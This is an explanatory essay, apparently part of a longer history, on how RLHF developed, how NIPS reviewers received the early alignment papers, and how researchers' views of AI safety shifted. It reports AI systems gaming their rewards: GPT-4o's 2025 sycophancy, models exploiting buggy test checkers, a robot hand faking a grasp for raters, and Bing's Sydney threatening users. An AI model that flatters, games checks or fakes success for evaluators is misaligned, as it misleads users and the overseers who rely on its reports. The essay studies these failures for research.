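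The method can also train chatbots, with people comparing two replies instead of two clips. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, as did Stiennon and colleagues in 2020. By 2023, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat, according to Casper, Davies and colleagues in their survey that year, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They credit the 2017 paper with popularising the standard method.

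The recipe changed in two ways. A language model has already learned to write from a huge body of text, so training starts from a capable policy instead of a random one. The usual objective keeps the new policy close to that starting point:

expected reward − λ × KL(new policy ‖ original model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for this change. Without this penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly.

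Developers also tend to collect all the comparisons first, then fit the reward model, and then train the policy. That brings back the problem from Pong. Casper and colleagues point out that the reward model is least accurate on unfamiliar outputs, and that training pushes the policy toward those outputs. Developers usually address this by pausing training from time to time to collect new labels.

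### Reward models beside automatic checks

For many problems in maths and coding, developers no longer need a reward model, because a program can compare the answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends automatic checks wherever the task allows them. They cost almost nothing to run, they return the same score every time, and flattery can't change that score. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, and according to the guide, learned rewards still have a place there.

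Training a model only with checks can also leave it unpleasant to use. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained purely on rule-based rewards, mixed languages in its answers. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 used checks in its early stages and added example answers and preference-based learning at the end. In 2025, OpenAI described a similar mixture, with reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and for whether users like them.

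DeepSeek has since moved further from the 2017 design. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model, which gives each answer a single number and needs many human labels. Instead, the language model itself judges answers against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek reports better performance with only a small set of human annotations. I would still want to see whether such a judge stays reliable under heavy optimisation, since a model that grades its own work may miss the same errors it makes.

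### How models game each kind of reward

Learned rewards can reinforce flattery, a well-documented problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

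OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop it. The users who tried the new version liked it, and the company trusted that result over expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off. Casper's group had warned of this problem in 2023. If human approval is both the training signal and the test, both can miss the same mistake.

Training can amplify a small bias. Under the penalised objective above, the ideal new policy gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/λ). Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point above correction. With λ = 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 40%. With λ = ⅓, which lets the policy move further from the original, the rate rises to 83%.

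The reward models that researchers can download are often biased towards replies that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took a large set of factual questions and generated 64 replies to each that endorsed a user's error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common where the reward model favoured agreement and less common where it favoured correction. So optimisation strengthens whichever tendency the reward model already has. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the people who compare the answers, who may prefer a supportive reply or share the user's misconception.

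Automatic checks aren't swayed by flattery, but they can have bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied realistic bugs in checkers for maths, code and calls to software tools. In controlled tests, optimising against these checkers produced behaviour that scored highly but was mostly wrong. These were small-scale simulations, but *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) cites several recent reports of frontier models exploiting previously unknown flaws in their tests. It provides 89 coding tasks with deliberately planted loopholes so that researchers can detect cheating automatically.

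An engineer can fix a bug in a checker, but a reward model that favours agreement may have learned its raters' preferences accurately, in which case the fault lies in the data. Shapira's group propose penalising agreement with false claims, but this requires a reliable detector of agreement, which the policy may also learn to exploit.

### Limits of human feedback

Casper and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan from the Berkeley papers, divide the problems with RLHF into those that better practice could fix, such as careless labelling, and those that would require a different method. Several problems in the second group go back to the design of the 2017 experiments.

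One limitation of comparisons is that they don't record how much better the preferred option is. In an example from the survey, option A is always worth 1. Option B is worth 10, but people overlook its value 60% of the time and count it as 0. They choose A in 60% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks A higher even though B is better.

Another problem is that raters disagree. In three major language-model projects, agreement among annotators, or between annotators and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%. A single reward model treats the disagreement as noise, so it learns the majority's preference. Replacing the raters with a rubric doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to decide what the rubric should reward.

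The hardest limit is that people can reward only what they can see and understand. In one experiment, raters watched flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The same problem arises with text from language models. In another study, human evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. Automatic checks have since replaced human judgment on some tasks that people judge badly, such as long calculations, but they can't detect when a summary has left out something important.

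## How did NIPS receive the papers, and did they make alignment acceptable to machine learning researchers?

NIPS published anonymous reviews of the papers it accepted, and the three alignment papers received ten in total. Most of the comments are about proofs, experiments and novelty.

### What the reviewers wrote

CIRL's four reviewers liked the framework more than the results. One said the model seemed novel but the paper needed an experiment with real data. Another liked that the framework covered both inverse reinforcement learning and optimal teaching, but found the theorems "quite straightforward" and some of the proofs hand-wavy. A third thought the paper's value depended on how realistic the model was, and complained that the first example didn't appear until page six.

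The harshest reviewer doubted the overall contribution and two of the proofs. One proof reduces a CIRL game to a single coordinator's problem. The reviewer didn't see how the robot could simulate a coordinator whose choices include the human's rule, and called the proof either wrong or unclear. It was probably just unclear, since Malik and colleagues built their faster planner on the same reduction two years later.

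Two reviewers asked whether the main finding, that expert demonstration isn't always the best way to teach, depended on the set-up. In the paper's worked example, the human and the robot have different actions available. In the grid experiment, the robot may have seen only one demonstration. A robot that watched an expert start from many cells might learn about every rewarding area without deliberate teaching.

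None of the four reviewers objected to the safety motive or gave it as a reason to accept the paper. They almost certainly noticed it, because the abstract begins with robots that should "pose no unwarranted risks". One reviewer came closest to commenting on it by asking for an explanation of the analogy with King Midas, whose wish turned everything he touched to gold, for readers who didn't know the story.

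The preferences paper, by Christiano and colleagues, divided its three reviewers. The first recommended accepting it and predicted that it would get "a lot of attention from the community". The second called the method a trivial extension of earlier ones. The third found the paper clear and technically sound but incremental, and was unenthusiastic if its main novelty was adding neural networks and harder tasks. The third reviewer described the algorithm fairly, but the paper did get the attention the first had predicted.

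The third reviewer was also bothered that agents trained on synthetic labels sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward, and didn't accept the paper's explanation. The first reviewer suspected that people judge a clip partly by how promising the situation looks, which would give the agent useful hints about the future. That might explain good results with human labels, but it can't explain those with synthetic labels, which depended only on the reward within each clip.

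Safety doesn't come up in any of these three reviews. The problem that the first reviewer called important was how to train an agent whose reward function is unclear.

*Inverse Reward Design* received the warmest reviews. One reviewer told Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that the paper offered useful new perspectives on "the value alignment problem", the only use of that term in the ten reviews. The same reviewer wanted a test on a real task, with a reward function written by a person. Another thought the work was relevant to the real world but asked for a clear definition of reward hacking, and couldn't tell from the paper's picture of a race why the designed reward would fail.

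The remaining IRD reviewer considered the topic "highly relevant" to NIPS but thought the central equation might rest on a confusion. The normalising constant in Bayes' rule is a sum over the possible true rewards and can usually be ignored. The paper's Z is instead a sum over possible proxies, and it can't be ignored in IRD because it differs from one candidate true reward to the next. The reviewer revised the score after Hadfield-Menell's group explained this part of the paper.

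The reviewers treated the papers as ordinary technical work and did not discuss risks from advanced AI. But these reviews are all of accepted papers, so we can't tell from them whether NIPS reviewers rejected other papers for being about safety.

### Posters, a talk and a workshop

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented CIRL as a poster in 2016 and *Inverse Reward Design* (IRD) as an oral, the most selective format, in 2017. Abel (2017), in *NIPS 2017 Notes*, recorded 40 orals, 112 shorter spotlight talks and 527 posters among that year's accepted papers. The conference programme lists the preferences paper by Christiano and colleagues, the most influential of the three, as a poster, a less prominent slot than IRD's.

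People who already cared about safety were pleased with the 2016 conference. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, was happy to find "a lot of AI-safety-related content" and picked out six papers on long-term safety. Four of them appeared only at workshops, which select papers separately and usually less strictly. The two from the main conference were CIRL and a paper on how an agent can explore an unknown environment without getting into situations it can't reverse. These two made up about 0.4% of the main conference's 568 papers, although Krakovna was choosing highlights rather than counting every safety paper. Most of the six concerned inverse reinforcement learning, and Krakovna hoped for more variety the following year.

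David Abel, a reinforcement learning researcher at Brown University from outside the safety field, had the impression that safety research was "starting to mix with the broader machine learning community" (Abel 2017, *NeurIPS 2017*). He welcomed this and pointed out that many machine learning researchers had long worked on some of the same problems with different motives and vocabulary. *Inverse Reward Design* was among the papers Abel was excited to read.

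Alignment was still a small part of what Abel saw that week, and none of Abel's five highlights was about it. They included Ali Rahimi's complaint that machine learning had become alchemy, Kate Crawford's talk on bias and Joelle Pineau's talk on reproducibility. Pieter Abbeel did list value alignment among the open challenges in a talk on robots, but Abbeel had co-written both Berkeley papers.

The 2017 conference also had a full workshop on the subject, on Saturday 9 December. In *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues invited work on three challenges: learning complex rewards that reflect human preferences, making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and coping with the limited rationality and incomplete information of both machines and users. They presented misalignment as a familiar problem with human employees and a practical one with agents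 that hack their rewards, and argued that the whole AI community needed answers.

Two of the workshop's five organisers, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, had co-written both Berkeley papers. A third, Jacob Steinhardt, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the other two were David Duvenaud and David Krueger. Because its organisers already worked in the field, the workshop is weak evidence that other machine learning researchers had accepted alignment, but NIPS did host a day-long event under that name. In December 2025, alignment researchers held their own workshop in San Diego just before NeurIPS, and Gleave opened it with *AI in 2025*, a survey of the year.

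### What researchers thought before and after

The best baseline is a survey run from 3 May to 28 June 2016, around the time the CIRL paper came out. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Of these, 352 (21%) replied, each answering a random subset of the questions.

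Some of the questions were about Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI might do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Seventy percent of respondents thought this was at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. So most respondents already took the argument seriously before any of the three papers reached NIPS, but they didn't think the problem was urgent.

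In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the questions with 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important in the field | 39% | 54% |
| It is harder or much harder than other problems in the field | 33% | 57% |
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does | 48% | 70% |

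These comparisons are reasonable but not exact. The published 2016 results label the second-highest answer on importance "an important problem", while the 2023 results label it "very important". In 2023, some respondents also saw an extra example about reducing bias in the safety-priority question, but this made no significant difference to their answers. The 2023 survey also drew on more venues, although Grace and colleagues found no sign that this had much effect on opinion.

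The people who reply to such surveys may be unusually worried. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey might be biased towards alarm, and only 15% of those contacted took part. The Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project, which both fund safety research, supported the 2016 survey. However, Grace and colleagues didn't mention the subject in their invitations, and found only small differences in background between those who replied and those who didn't. A constant bias would also raise both years' figures, so the increase between them would stay roughly the same.

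The success of chatbots can't explain most of the increase in support for giving safety more priority, because most of it came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Support rose only slightly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A separate survey of 524 authors from two leading conferences had already found in 2019 that a strong majority favored more safety research.

Opinions about what to work on changed less. In 2023, respondents still didn't generally think alignment was more valuable to work on than other problems. No survey included questions about whether people had read the three papers or whether the papers had changed their minds.

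AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys lists a further round in 2024, with results to follow. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2023 round in a journal article published in October 2025.

### When safety papers became common

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, as part of a critique of how little attention safety researchers pay to racial harm. Of these, 19,441 came from NeurIPS, more than from any other conference. Silva counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, but not general research on reliability.

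| Year | Safety papers at the ten conferences | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Safety was still a tiny subject at these venues in 2020, three years after the preferences paper, which suggests that the NIPS papers did not make it respectable by themselves. The steepest rise in publications began after 2023, when chatbots were in wide use and companies were hiring people to improve their behavior.

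Broader literature searches find earlier growth from a low base. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, date a significant increase to 2015, before any of the three papers existed. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates it to 2016 and attributes part of it to the spread of deep learning.

### Other explanations

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in the same month as CIRL and gave machine learning researchers a list of problems they could work on without believing in superintelligence. Russell received a grant from the Future of Life Institute before the CIRL paper, and his Berkeley center received its launch grant between the paper's release and the conference. This funding can explain some of the acceptance of alignment among researchers, and can also partly explain why the papers were written.

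In January 2017, the institute brought leading AI researchers to Asilomar in California. The program included an afternoon on superintelligence among sessions on autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, so people could attend without admitting that they had come to discuss superintelligence. Prominent speakers called for an end to the taboo on safety research, and the audience applauded. One participant thought the meeting had convinced everyone that the others agreed, whether or not they did.

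It is also hard to say how much of the acceptance came from CIRL and how much from Stuart Russell's reputation and his concern about AI. He was already prominent in the field and argued the case for alignment in public, and the survey used his words.

The papers gave researchers something to cite and extend. A student could improve CIRL's planning algorithm or find a better way to choose comparisons, and submit the result to a leading conference as normal research. That probably helped make alignment acceptable, but the survey and publication figures can't separate its effect from other influences.

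The case that the preferences paper helped make alignment acceptable is stronger than for the other two, because companies came to use its method in training chatbots. The boom in language models could also explain the growth of safety research, but the paper contributed to that boom.

### The concern or the technique?

Researchers can use RLHF without sharing the worry that led to it. In Silva's count, interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and training models to behave as intended make up 72% of safety papers. Control of untrusted systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together account for 28 of 2,182 papers. Silva concluded that the field's published research almost never addresses the catastrophic risks used to argue for it in public. An interpretability researcher may be worried about catastrophe without mentioning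 it in the abstract, so the true share of work motivated by these risks is probably higher. Even so, the techniques have clearly spread at machine learning conferences faster than the argument for them.

Christiano never meant RLHF to be the whole solution. In 2023 he recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. They therefore took little interest in what would go wrong once it worked. He hoped a working version would get people to study the harder problems, such as actions whose consequences are difficult to judge, or an AI that behaves well until it can do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. He had considered using only simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

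Christiano thinks it is hard to make progress on advanced alignment problems without first building the basic solution. He argues that most audiences won't care that RLHF would fail to fix some speculative problem if nobody has implemented RLHF or seen the problem. Later proposals also use parts of RLHF. In debate, for example, AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and training still depends on a reward learned from costly human decisions.

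Christiano's critics in the safety community thought his work on RLHF had done more harm than good. They argued that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, which brings dangerous systems closer, and that it hides bad behaviour without removing the cause. Christiano replied that other developers would have found RLHF or some cruder fix anyway, and he thought researchers could still study models trained without it. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

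One critic thought the harm was much greater. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano thought that the simple chat interface and free access mattered more, and that a model trained on good example conversations would have had a similar effect. Their views were closer than they first appeared, because Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5% once the critic explained that he put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Nobody can check these guesses, because they are about a world without ChatGPT.

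In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began insulting and threatening users. The critic suspected that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as evidence that a commercial chatbot needs the technique. Christiano blamed poor training, because Sydney repeated itself more than earlier models trained without RLHF. Neither knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the case did little to settle their disagreement.

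The objection Christiano himself found most compelling was that safety researchers could have worked on other things and waited for somebody else to develop RLHF, because the methods he had hoped to build on it mostly didn't work well with models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results in models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He also warned against treating every improvement in RLHF as progress on alignment, and wanted researchers to explain which important failure their work would address.
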